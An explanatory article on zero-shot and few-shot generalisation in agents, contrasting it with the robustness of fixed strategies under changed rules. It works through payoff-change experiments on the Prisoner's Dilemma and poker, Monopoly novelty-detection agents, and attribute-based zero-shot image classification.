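# Zero-shot and few-shot generalisation in agents facing unseen conditions, and how it differs from the robustness of a fixed strategy

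## What counts as unseen for an agent, and what do zero-shot and few-shot mean?

Generalisation, in machine learning, is the ability of a trained system to do well on cases that were not in its training. For an agent, which is a system that chooses actions, a new case might be an unfamiliar level of a video game or a goal it has never been given. Zero-shot generalisation is good performance on such a task at the first attempt, with no prior data from it. Few-shot generalisation is good performance after a small number of examples or attempts. Research on perturbed games instead measures how a fixed strategy's results change when the rules or payoffs change, which is usually called robustness. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) ran experiments of this kind on the Prisoner's Dilemma and poker in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*. They list zero-shot and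 few-shot generalisation as adjacent problems, and the vocabularies overlap enough to cause confusion.

### The parts of a game

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

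The agent is one of the players. Its environment is everything else, including the scoring, the number of rounds and the other player. The points it earns in a round are its reward. An episode is one match, and the return is the total reward over the episode, often written as $G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from zero, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1; values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Two players who cooperate throughout a five-round match each have a return of 15 if $\gamma=1$, and of about 12.3 if $\gamma=0.9$.

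A policy, or strategy, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, from what it has observed. Tit-for-Tat, a famous policy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Against a player that always defects, it earns 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 over five rounds. A task is one environment together with one objective. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, write a task as a pair of parameters, one for how the environment responds to actions and one for the reward. Scoring as many points as possible against Tit-for-Tat is one task, and keeping the two players' scores level is another task in the same environment.

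Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, from rewards. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the traditional set-up, in which the agent starts with no knowledge of the environment or the task and must explore to find rewarding actions. Researchers commonly test the policy in the same environment where it trained. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) criticises this practice and points to policies that failed when only the random seed of the starting position changed.

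### What can be new

Kirk and colleagues sort the differences between tasks into four kinds, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has a version of each. The appearance changes if the cooperate button turns from green to red. The right move stays the same, so the agent only has to recognise the situation. The level changes if the agent takes over a match half-way, with three defections already on record. In video games, a new level is usually a new layout. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, generates each one from a number called a seed. The dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to an action, change if a faulty button reverses one press in ten. A new road surface similarly changes the dynamics for a self-driving car.

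The remaining kind is a change in the reward function, which covers two situations. In the first, the organisers might cut the prize for defecting alone from 5 points to 2 and tell nobody. The agent can then find out only from its own score, and only if its policy uses the score. Tit-for-Tat does not. In the second, someone gives the agent a new goal, such as keeping the scores level, so it knows what has changed. Formally, both changes replace one reward function with another. Kirk and colleagues observe that when rewards vary between tasks, the policy often needs some indication of the current reward, because otherwise no single policy could solve all the tasks.

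Other players can be new too. Kirk and colleagues leave them out as a separate field, though they grant that one could treat a co-player mathematically as part of the dynamics. Co-players are hard to ignore in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a new opponent can change the best move in every round but the last. Over five rounds, the best reply to Tit-for-Tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, while the best reply to a constant defector is to defect throughout. Kirk and colleagues also assume that the available actions stay the same, which excludes some of the poker experiments by Kejriwal and colleagues, where the change restricts what a player may bet.

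Researchers have studied some of these kinds of novelty more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state or level, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Most vary more than one of these. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. This is mostly because redrawing a scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. The count is some years old, but it means that much of the early evidence on zero-shot generalisation concerns new appearances and layouts, whereas the perturbed-game experiments change payoffs and rules.

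### New draws and new distributions

An unseen task can still come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In the standard Procgen test, a policy trains on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps and then faces the full range of levels that the game can generate. Nearly all of those are new to the policy, but they come from the same generator as the 200. By contrast, a policy moved from a simulator to a real robot faces conditions that no seed of the simulator can produce.

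Where designers control a setting directly, they can judge how far a test is from training. Suppose training covers gravity from 8 to 12 metres per second squared. A test at 10.3 lies between values the agent has met (interpolation), and a test at 20 lies beyond them (extrapolation). Combining familiar values in an unfamiliar way falls between the two, and Kirk and colleagues call it combinatorial interpolation. An example is a test with strong wind and strong gravity when strong wind only ever came with weak gravity in training.

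A task can be unseen and still come from the distribution an agent trained on, so "unseen" alone is a weaker claim than it may seem. In ColorGrid, a toy game used by Grigsby and colleagues, an agent looks for the most rewarding cell of an n-by-n grid whose cells can appear in any order. A 3-by-3 grid has 9!, or 362,880, arrangements, and a 9-by-9 grid has more than $10^{120}$, so an agent could meet a new grid every time without leaving its training distribution. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) notes that if tasks vary continuously, every test task is almost surely one that training never produced, whereas if the list of tasks is finite, a model could memorise all of them. "Unseen" is a stronger claim when it refers to tasks to which the training distribution gave no weight. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*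 (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) notes that generalising to such tasks is harder.

This distinction applies only to trained agents. Tit-for-Tat is a hand-written rule, so it has no training distribution that a new payoff table could fall inside or outside.

### What a shot is, and what an agent may use

A shot is one unit of help with the new task, and the unit differs from field to field. In classification, it is a labelled example. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) gives the common definition, in which zero-shot learning concerns classes that the model never saw in training and few-shot learning concerns classes that it saw only a few times. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) describes its system as zero-shot even though the system collects images from the web by searching for the name of the new class, because by convention only images that a human has annotated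 count as shots.

For a language model, a shot is a worked example in the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as its input could hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same throughout. Adapting to material in the input in this way is called in-context learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to activate knowledge from the original training. Brown and colleagues meant their terms to cover both learning a task from scratch and recognising a pattern from training. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), practitioners often use "in-context learning"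 only where the model seems to be learning something new.

In reinforcement learning, a shot is one attempt at a task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) defines K-shot learning as adapting to a new task from K runs of the policy on it. Grigsby and colleagues describe a setting with k unscored episodes, after which only attempt k + 1 counts. In the notation of Beck and colleagues, K = 0 means that every attempt counts towards the score. The agent may still improve from one attempt to the next, so K = 0 is not the same as zero-shot generalisation.

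An agent learning from attempts has to gather its own data, rather than being given labelled examples. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a stranger's kitchen, with pots in closed cabinets and spices on high shelves. The robot has to decide which cupboard to open, and a few badly chosen attempts may teach it very little.

In the strictest setting, the agent gets no data from the new task before scoring begins. Kirk and colleagues rule out training on the test task, but they score a whole episode, so a policy with memory can adapt within it. Tit-for-Tat, for example, responds to a new opponent from the second round.

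A method can receive side information about a new class or task without seeing any examples of it. Side information is a description, such as a list of attributes, an instruction or a reward function, and zero-shot methods use a lot of it. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict video frames from head-mounted cameras worn by young children, then used hand-designed procedures to extract motion and depth from its predictions. They call these procedures zero-shot because each one specifies how to do the task and supplies no labelled examples.

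The main senses of "zero-shot" look like this side by side.

| Where people use the term | What is new | What the system receives | What there is zero of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A class absent from training | A description of the class, such as its name or attributes | Labelled examples of the class |
| Zero-shot generalisation in reinforcement learning | An environment, such as a level | What it observes during its first attempt, and sometimes a statement of the goal | Earlier attempts at the task, or other data from it |
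| Zero-shot reinforcement learning | A reward function, usually in a known environment | The reward function, or a set of states with their rewards | Further training or planning |
| Prompting a language model | The user's task, which training may or may not have contained | An instruction in words | Worked examples in the prompt, and changes to the weights |

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, "zero-shot" has an unusual meaning. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) requires the agent to produce a good policy immediately after it learns the reward function, using only elementary computations. The paper acknowledges that the method is "truly zero-shot" only if someone supplies the reward as an explicit function, and few-shot if the agent gets a sample of states with their rewards. It describes that sample as relatively small, but four years later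 Grigsby and colleagues describe it as large. They conclude, with some justification, that zero-shot reinforcement learning is by design unsuited to zero-shot generalisation as people typically define it.

The limit on computation is also vague. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) rule out further training and explicit planning, but find no agreed limit on other computation at test time. They propose a strict standard under which the computation needed to obtain a policy must not grow with the number of behaviours the system has stored. Some methods that the field accepts as zero-shot do not meet this standard.

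### What stays fixed

A player that always defects has a fixed action, which nothing in the match alters. Tit-for-Tat varies its moves with the opponent, but its rule for choosing the next move from the history of play stays the same. Kejriwal and colleagues treat their agents as immutable in this second sense, so they can also say, without contradiction, that agents such as Tit-for-Tat learn something from earlier play. From here on, a fixed strategy means a policy whose rule nobody rewrites after deployment.

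An agent's weights can also stay fixed, but that does not quite settle whether its rule is fixed. Suppose a language model with frozen weights plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its user replaces the instruction to maximise points with an instruction to keep the scores level. The model may then respond to the same history of play with different moves. Its rule has changed if "history" means only the moves in the match, but not if it means everything that enters the network, including the prompt.

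The same ambiguity arises in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Beck and colleagues present two standard methods. MAML, the method from the 2017 paper on K-shot learning, adjusts the weights after a batch of attempts at the new task, so the weights and the rule both change. RL² keeps the weights fixed but carries a hidden state, the network's working memory, from one attempt to the next, so its fifth attempt may differ greatly from its first. Yet Beck and colleagues note that such a learning procedure and its policy can be treated as a single policy that depends on the whole history. On that view, a trained RL² agent is as fixed as Tit-for-Tat. An experimenter who changes the payoffs measures few-shot adaptation only if the agent keeps its memory between matches, but might report the result as robustness either way.

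How well can an agent do on its first attempt at a task that was not in its training, and what kind of preparation helps? How much can a few examples or attempts improve its performance? When the game changes but the strategy stays fixed, what happens to the results, and can we learn anything from them about the ability to generalise?

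## What happens to a fixed strategy when the rules of its game change?

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, new payoffs can turn the loser of a match into the winner even if neither player changes a move. Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker's payoff). By default, Kejriwal and colleagues set R = 6, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 1.

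If Tit-for-Tat plays 100 rounds against Defector, which always defects, it cooperates in round 1 and defects in the other 99. It scores 0 + 99 × 1 = 99, and Defector scores 10 + 99 × 1 = 109. The fifth change that Kejriwal and colleagues tested sets R = 1, S = 10, T = 0 and P = 6. Neither strategy's moves depend on the payoffs, so both play as before, but Tit-for-Tat scores 10 + 99 × 6 = 604 and Defector scores 0 + 99 × 6 = 594.

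### Thirty strategies, twenty changes

Kejriwal and colleagues took 30 strategies from the Axelrod software library, including Defector, Cooperator, several variants of Tit-for-Tat, and Grudger, which cooperates until its opponent defects. The 30 also include three Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action from the points it has earned. A Q-learner adjusts its play during a match, but the rule it uses to do so doesn't change, so it still counts as a fixed strategy.

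Each pair of strategies played 100 rounds under the default payoffs and under each of 20 changed versions. Some changes are trivial, such as multiplying all four payoffs by 10 or by 100. Others reorder the payoffs, and change 12 sets all of them to 100. The results for each version form a 30-by-30 matrix, with strategy i's score against strategy j in row i and column j. Multiplying the payoffs by 100 leaves the matrix unchanged, and equal scores appear as 0.5, so the entries appear to be shares of the two players' combined points. If so, Tit-for-Tat's entry against Defector is 99/208, or 0.48, under the default payoffs and 604/1198, or 0.50, under change 5.

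Two measures summarise these matrices. Per-agent robustness is a strategy's mean score over all its opponents after the change. If $M^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the entry for strategy i against strategy j under change k, and there are m strategies, then

$$\rho_i(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} M^{(k)}_{ij}.$$

Global impact describes a change rather than a strategy: it summarises how far the change disrupts the whole population's results. It has to count the size of each movement and ignore the direction, because whatever share one player gains, the other loses, and the signed movements would cancel out. The simplest formula of this kind is the average absolute change per entry, with k = 0 for the default payoffs:

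$$I(k)=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|M^{(k)}_{ij}-M^{(0)}_{ij}\right|.$$

A tournament small enough to calculate by hand shows how the measures work. Suppose only Cooperator, Defector and Tit-for-Tat take part, and each also plays a copy of itself. The table gives their mean scores under the default payoffs, under change 9 (R = P = 60, S = T = 20,000) and under change 5.

| | Default | Change 9 | Change 5 |
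|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Defector | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Global impact, by the formula above | 0 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The full experiment produced a similar pattern. Cooperator and Defector varied most, with robustness values from about 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the change. Tit-for-Tat and its variants varied little. Punisher, which responds to defections by defecting for a proportionate period, fell in between.

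Kejriwal and colleagues also ran a t-test for each strategy to check whether its mean robustness over the 20 changes differed from its baseline score. The difference was significant at the 99% level for 27 of the 30 strategies, and at the 95% level for one more. It was not significant for Appeaser, which switches its move whenever the opponent defects, or for an adaptive version of Tit-for-Tat.

Ordinary Tit-for-Tat is therefore among the steadiest strategies and also among those with a significant change. This is possible because a t-test compares the average shift with the spread of the results, so even a tiny shift is significant when the spread is very narrow. The test also treats the 20 changes as a random sample of all possible changes, but they are a hand-picked list with a lot of repetition. Two only rescale the payoffs and so reproduce the default matrix, and six others produce the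 same matrix as one another, for a reason shown in the next calculation. I would read "27 of 30" as a fact about this list rather than about rule changes in general.

### Why some payoff changes matter more

Kejriwal and colleagues describe the global impact of changes 1, 2 and 3 as minimal, that of 10, 11, 17 and 18 as moderate, and that of 5, 6, 7, 8, 14, 15 and 20 as high. They say they can measure a change's impact only after running the tournament, and have no model to forecast it. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a little algebra can provide much of that forecast. The derivation here uses their payoff table but is not theirs.

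Call the players A and B. Let $c$ be the number of rounds in which both cooperate, $d$ the number in which both defect, $a$ the number in which only A defects, and $b$ the number in which only B defects. The scores are then

$$s_A = Rc + Pd + Ta + Sb, \qquad s_B = Rc + Pd + Sa + Tb.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes R and P, because both players receive these payoffs together:

$$s_A - s_B = (T-S)(a-b).$$

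In the match between Tit-for-Tat (A) and Defector (B), $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The difference is therefore −10 under the default payoffs, where T − S = 10, and +10 under change 5, where T − S = −10.

If both strategies look only at past moves, a new payoff table cannot alter $a$ or $b$, so the winner depends on the sign of T − S. If T stays larger than S, the same player wins as before. If T equals S, every match is a tie. If T is smaller than S, the winner and loser swap in every match that had a winner. The following table sorts the 20 changes by this rule.

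| Payoffs | Changes | Effect on each match | Impact as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| T > S | 1, 2, 3, 4, 13, 16, 19 | Same player ahead | Minimal for 1, 2 and 3 |
| T = S | 9, 10, 11, 12, 17, 18 | Scores level | Moderate for 10, 11, 17 and 18 |
| T < S | 5, 6, 7, 8, 14, 15, 20 | Other player ahead | High for all seven |

The seven changes with a high impact are exactly those where T is smaller than S, and all four with a moderate impact have T equal to S. This makes sense because levelling the scores moves each entry to 0.5, while reversing the result moves it past 0.5. The six changes in the middle row all produce the same matrix, with 0.5 in every cell.

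The sign of T − S does not settle how large a winner's share will be. That also depends on the total number of points:

$$\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}=\frac12+\frac{(T-S)(a-b)}{2(s_A+s_B)}.$$

R and P also affect a strategy's share of the points, because they change the total. Under change 3, for example, T rises to 1,000 and P only to 6. Defector still beats Tit-for-Tat, now by 1,594 to 594, so its share rises from 0.52 to 0.73.

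The same algebra explains why Tit-for-Tat is so steady. The difference $a - b$ is A's total number of defections minus B's, since rounds in which both defect cancel out. Tit-for-Tat answers each of its opponent's defections with one of its own in the next round, so it can only leave a last-round defection unanswered. Its $a - b$ is therefore always 0 or −1, whatever the opponent does and however long the match. Cooperator never defects and Defector always does, so their values can reach −100 and +100. Much of Tit-for-Tat's robustness comes from this small difference in defections and would survive almost any payoff table, but one round can occasionally outweigh all the others. Under change 20 (R = 6, S = 15,200, T = 1,110, P = 1), Tit-for-Tat beats Defector by 15,299 to 1,209, a share of 0.93.

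The argument does not cover every strategy in the experiment. The Q-learners use their scores, so new payoffs may lead them to different moves. The same may hold for Firm but Fair, which the paper describes as defecting if payoffs are low, and for Adaptive, which tries a set sequence of moves and then keeps to what worked best. For strategies that choose partly at random, $a - b$ varies from match to match and the argument holds on average. When T = S, however, the difference in scores is zero whatever the players do, so that result applies to all 30 strategies.

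### What a relative score leaves out

In their abstract, Kejriwal and colleagues describe per-agent robustness as a "relative performance shift", but their formula doesn't measure a shift because it leaves out the baseline. For example, Change 1 multiplies all the payoffs by 100, which doesn't affect how the strategies perform relative to each other. A measure of shift would be zero for all 30 strategies, but the formula gives each its ordinary score, so a strategy that was already winning looks robust. Subtracting the baseline, $\rho_i(k)-\rho_i(0)$, could fix this.

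If the entries are shares, the two entries for any pair add up to 1, so the average robustness of the whole population is 0.5 under every possible change. A change that ruined every member equally would therefore not lower any member's robustness.

Change 4 comes close to this. It sets R = 1 and P = 6 and leaves T and S unchanged, so two defectors now earn more than two cooperators. Two Tit-for-Tat players still cooperate with each other, but each now earns 100 points over 100 rounds instead of 600. Two Defectors go from 100 points each to 600. The matrix entry is 0.5 in all four cases, so the robustness measure does not reflect that Tit-for-Tat has lost five-sixths of its earnings against another Tit-for-Tat player.

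The paper's title places the work in zero-sum worlds, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the combined payoff is always the same. Under the default payoffs, two cooperators earn 12 points between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 10, and two defectors earn 2. Of the 20 changes, only change 12 makes the total constant, by making all the payoffs equal. Converting points to shares also makes the sum constant, which may be what Kejriwal and colleagues had in mind. But it removes the benefit of cooperating, which is the reason people study this game. The paper leaves games with mixed motives to future work, although the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of one.

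Their account of change 20 has a related flaw. They write that the change makes cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other player does. Cooperating is better against a defector, earning 15,200 points rather than 1, but defecting is better against a cooperator, earning 1,110 rather than 6. The best reply for a player who wants points is therefore the opposite of the other's move. Cooperation is dominant only for a player who wants to finish ahead of the other, since a lone defector falls 14,090 points behind. That aim can lead to a much lower score. For example, two Cooperators earn 600 points each over 100 rounds, whereas two players who took turns defecting alone would earn 815,500 each.

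Under change 9, the choice of strategy doesn't affect who wins, because T equals S, but it greatly affects how many points the players earn. Over 100 rounds, two Cooperators earn 6,000 points each, while a Cooperator and a Defector earn 2 million each. A player who cared about points would therefore have good reason to learn the new rules. Kejriwal and colleagues' claim that the choice of strategy has no bearing on the payoff is true of who wins, but not of the point totals.

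A steady strategy is not necessarily a successful one. With T above S, Tit-for-Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. It won Robert Axelrod's tournaments because it got other strategies to cooperate and so collected a high total, but that success depended on which strategies it faced. *A new preprint* (2025), a post about the Axelrod library and its latest results, reports that Tit-for-Tat did not win a tournament with every strategy in the library, now more than 250. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) describes simulations with over 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments. Strategies that excelled in Axelrod's original conditions often failed against a wider range of opponents, so a strategy can fail without any change in the payoffs.

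### Ten poker players, five rule changes

Poker fits the zero-sum description better, since two players can only win each other's chips. Kejriwal and colleagues used two-player Texas Hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and shared cards then appear in three stages, the flop, the turn and the river. The players bet before the flop and after each stage. A player who folds gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the best hand wins at the showdown.

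The ten strategies are hand-written. One always raises if it has the money, one always calls (matches the bet), and one picks its actions at random. Several others play only if their private cards are good, and two "background" players follow more detailed plans. Each pair played 1,000 hands under each version of the rules. The score is a cash ratio, where 0.5 means an even match.

One of the five changes scrambles the ranking of hands, so a lone high card might beat a full house. Another scrambles the ranking of individual cards, so a 5 might beat an ace. A third removes every card below 10 from the deck. A fourth makes the players swap hands just before the showdown, and the fifth restricts the betting, for example to going all-in or folding on the flop.

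Most of these changes had little effect. Swapping hands had a global impact of about 0.09 and the all-in-or-fold rule about 0.07, while the other three changes had much less. If global impact is the average absolute change per entry, an impact of 0.09 would shift a typical even match to about 59–41. Kejriwal and colleagues caution that a larger set of poker changes might well include more disruptive ones.

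The swap mainly changed the results of the always-call and always-raise players. Kejriwal and colleagues interpret this as a penalty on rigid betting, but the rule should have a slightly different effect. A choosy player, who stays in only with good cards, now gives those cards to the opponent. Players who ignore their own cards should therefore gain against choosy opponents, even if their results become erratic overall.

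The random player had the highest average robustness of the ten. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that a rule change hardly affects a strategy with no pattern to disrupt. That may be part of the reason, but robustness here is the mean score after the change, and the random player was already doing well before it. One of the background players usually had a cash ratio between 0.46 and 0.56, but only 0.24 against the random player, and the other also struggled against it. A likely reason is that six of the ten strategies fold on the flop whenever an opponent goes all-in, which the random player sometimes does. Its top score may therefore reflect weaknesses in its opponents more than the effect of rule changes.

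*PokerOWL* (2026), a follow-up from the same institute, tested a trained player. Its central agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action. The agent learned limit Texas Hold'em, a version with capped bets, under the standard rules, then played at a table of eight under 25 different rule changes. About half of the changes hurt its results.

One of these changes bans folding. At a table with a mix of opponents, the ban raised the random player's average cash from about 40 to 200 and lowered the trained agent's from 235 to 214. *PokerOWL* concludes that the random player outperformed the others, but its figures still put the trained agent slightly ahead. All four types of player ended up between 197 and 214, with margins of error of around 50, so a safer conclusion is that the ban removed everyone's advantage. A deck weighted towards high cards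 affected the players less evenly. The trained agent's cash fell from about 288 to 135, while the cash of a rule-based player that bets on good hands rose from 204 to 295.

Changes can also interact, which testing them one at a time would not reveal. When *PokerOWL* combined changes in pairs, the trained agent's average cash ranged from 96 to 775 across pairs that all added a cautious opponent. Some combinations improved the agent's results even though it did not adapt.

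### Detecting, characterising and adapting

The work of Kejriwal and colleagues came out of SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. The programme aimed to build agents that cope with changes their designers did not foresee. Measurements on fixed strategies show how much such an agent could gain. The agent has to detect that something has changed, characterise the change (work out what it is), and adapt its play.

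In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe testing agents on Monopoly for the SAIL-ON programme. SAIL-ON defined a novelty as a situation that violates an agent's explicit or implicit assumptions about its world. How much a novelty matters depends on the rest of the rules. A player must normally own both dark-blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, before building houses on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build at once, so a good player would rush to buy it. If both turn lime green, a player still needs to own both before building, so the change makes no real difference.

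In these tests, an agent plays a series of games against three rule-based opponents that do not adapt. At some point, perhaps the tenth game of forty, the organisers change the rules for the rest of the series. They do not tell the agent or its developers beforehand when or how the rules will change. The agent has to signal when it is confident that something is different, and it may not withdraw to retrain. Kejriwal and Thomas compare the share of games it wins before and after the change. They also look separately at the last games, because adapting may take a few attempts.

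### A Monopoly agent that works out the new rule

Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, built an agent with a separate mechanism for each of the three parts. It keeps an explicit list of the rules it assumes, including prices, fines and what each action does. After every move, it uses these rules to predict the state of the game and treats a mismatch with the observed state as a novelty.

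Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail. The agent's rules put the fine at $50, so it predicts a balance of $450, but it observes $477. It then treats the fine as unknown, considers every whole number from 1 to 500, and discards those that would not produce the observed balance. That leaves $23 as the only possible fine. Thai and colleagues do this with answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds all the combinations of facts that satisfy a set of rules. The agent has several modules that work this way, each of which searches for a particular kind of change.

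The agent then adapts mostly by planning with the corrected rules. To choose a move, it simulates several short continuations of the game for each option. A full game of Monopoly is too long and too random to simulate to the end, so the agent stops after a few moves and estimates the value of the position from the property it owns and its chances of completing a colour group. Both the simulator and the estimate use the numbers in the list of rules, so once the agent has corrected the fine, every later decision takes the new fine into account without retraining.

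The team that created the Monopoly test evaluated this agent on more than 60 hidden changes, in at least 600 series of 100 games. For speed, the evaluated version used ordinary Python code instead of the logic solver. The agent never raised a false alarm, and it detected every change except in the hardest group of one category, where it missed 20%. Thai and colleagues explain that some changes appear only in rare situations. For example, one change affects how a player may build on a complete colour group, and an agent that never completes the expensive green group will never encounter it.

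After the changes, the agent won roughly 74% to 99% of its games, or 113% to 152% of a 65% baseline. Before the changes, it won roughly 79% to 98%. These high win rates do not prove that adapting helped, because the same agent might have won nearly as often with its old rules. Thai and colleagues tested this in their own laboratory by switching off the agent's mechanism for handling novelty.

| Type of change | Win rate when adapting | Win rate with old rules |
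|---|---|---|
| New or altered actions | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Relations between properties | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Interactions between players | 89.6% | 72.5% |

Adapting raised the win rate by 7 to 17 percentage points, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 points. The right-hand column also measures robustness, and the agent with outdated rules still won more than two-thirds of its games. Thai and colleagues note that some of the changes barely affect play.

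An agent that detects more changes to a game does not always win more often after them. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent evaluation of an earlier agent from the same research groups. The agent won 76% of its games under the standard rules. It detected between 32% and 90% of changes, depending on their type. For one type, it detected only 32% but still won 82% of its games. For another, which involved new kinds of objects or actions, it detected 48% but won only 29%. This was the only type for which a competing agent did better, with the best winning 43%.

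Learned strategies may lose more performance when they stay fixed. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) trained two agents on Monopoly by reinforcement learning, one of them with an added map of the facts of the game. They then raised the price of many properties to $1,499 or cut many rents to zero. Both agents' win rates against a rule-based opponent dropped from about 48% to about 25%. With further training both recovered to about 50%, and the agent with the map got there much sooner. This retraining took place offline, which the SAIL-ON tests do not allow. For use during play, Peng and colleagues propose that the agent learn the new rules and then practise on imagined games between its moves. They tested how well it could learn the rules, but not the whole procedure. In a blind test, their detection method found 73.8% of the hidden changes and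 raised no false alarms.

Changes are fairly easy to detect in Monopoly, because a wrong fine or price is visible the first time it comes up. In poker, an agent may have only its own results to go by, and these vary with the cards. *PokerOWL* includes a simple agent that treats any fall in its cash below its average over the last ten tournaments as a sign of novelty, and then switches to a different network. The ban on folding began with tournament 21, but the agent switched at tournament 11 or 12 and folded most of the time until the ban began. Under the ban, it did slightly better than the unadapted agent against two of the three types of opponent. But its replacement network had been trained with folding banned, so its designers had to know about the change in advance. The agent built by Thai and colleagues can work out a new fine without being told about it, as long as it already has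 a module that looks for changes in fines.

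## How can a classifier handle a class it has seen in few examples, or in none?

The Monopoly agent could work out a new fine because it had already learned what a fine was. An image classifier can similarly use earlier knowledge to name an animal it has never seen. Much of the vocabulary of zero-shot and few-shot learning comes from image classification.

An ordinary classifier has one output for each class in its training data, so it can't label an image "zebra" if no training image had that label. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, proposed a way to recognise such unseen classes. They observed that researchers had hardly studied the problem, although it is the normal case, because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and people have collected and labelled images of very few. By the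 time of their later article, *Attribute-Based Classification for Zero-Shot Visual Object Categorization* (2014), the problem was also called "zero-data learning" and "zero-shot learning".

### Recognising a zebra from a description

The method relies on attributes that many classes share, such as having stripes or hooves. A person states which attributes each class has. Gao (2016), in course slides with the same title as the 2009 paper, points out that people do this once per class rather than once per image, so adding a new class takes very little work.

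Suppose the training images show tigers, horses, cows and dolphins. One classifier learns to detect stripes, another hooves, and a third whether the animal lives in water. The system has no images of zebras, pigs or seals, only their attributes. For a new photograph, the three classifiers give probabilities of 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.1 for living in water.

Direct Attribute Prediction, the better of the two methods that Lampert and colleagues tried, gives each unseen class $c$ a score for the image $x$:

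$$\text{score}(c)=\prod_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p(a_m^c\mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of attributes, and $a_m^c$ is the value (yes or no) that class $c$ has for attribute $m$. The numerator is the probability of that value given the image. The denominator is the share of training classes with that value. For stripes it is 0.25, because one of the four training classes has them.

| Unseen class | Stripes | Hooves | Lives in water | Score |
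|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Yes: 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 | Yes: 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | No: 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 | 6.91 |
| Pig | No: 0.1 / 0.75 = 0.13 | Yes: 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | No: 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Seal | No: 0.1 / 0.75 = 0.13 | No: 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | Yes: 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 | 0.02 |

The zebra has the highest score by a factor of 27. Dividing by the training share makes unusual attributes count for more. The classifiers assign a 90% probability to the animal having stripes and the same probability to it not living in water, but stripes are rarer, so they raise the score three times as much.

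Multiplying the terms treats each attribute as independent evidence, which is often wrong. If the list also included flippers, an animal that lives in water would get credit twice for much the same thing. The method also can't distinguish two classes with identical attributes.

The other method, Indirect Attribute Prediction, starts with an ordinary classifier for the seen classes. If that classifier rates the zebra photograph as 60% horse, 30% tiger and 10% cow, the probability of stripes is 0.3 and the probability of hooves is 0.7. Zebra still gets the highest score, but only 2.24 against 1.74 for pig. A zebra looks like both a horse and a tiger, but the probabilities of the seen classes must add up to 1, so a higher probability for horse leaves less for tiger.

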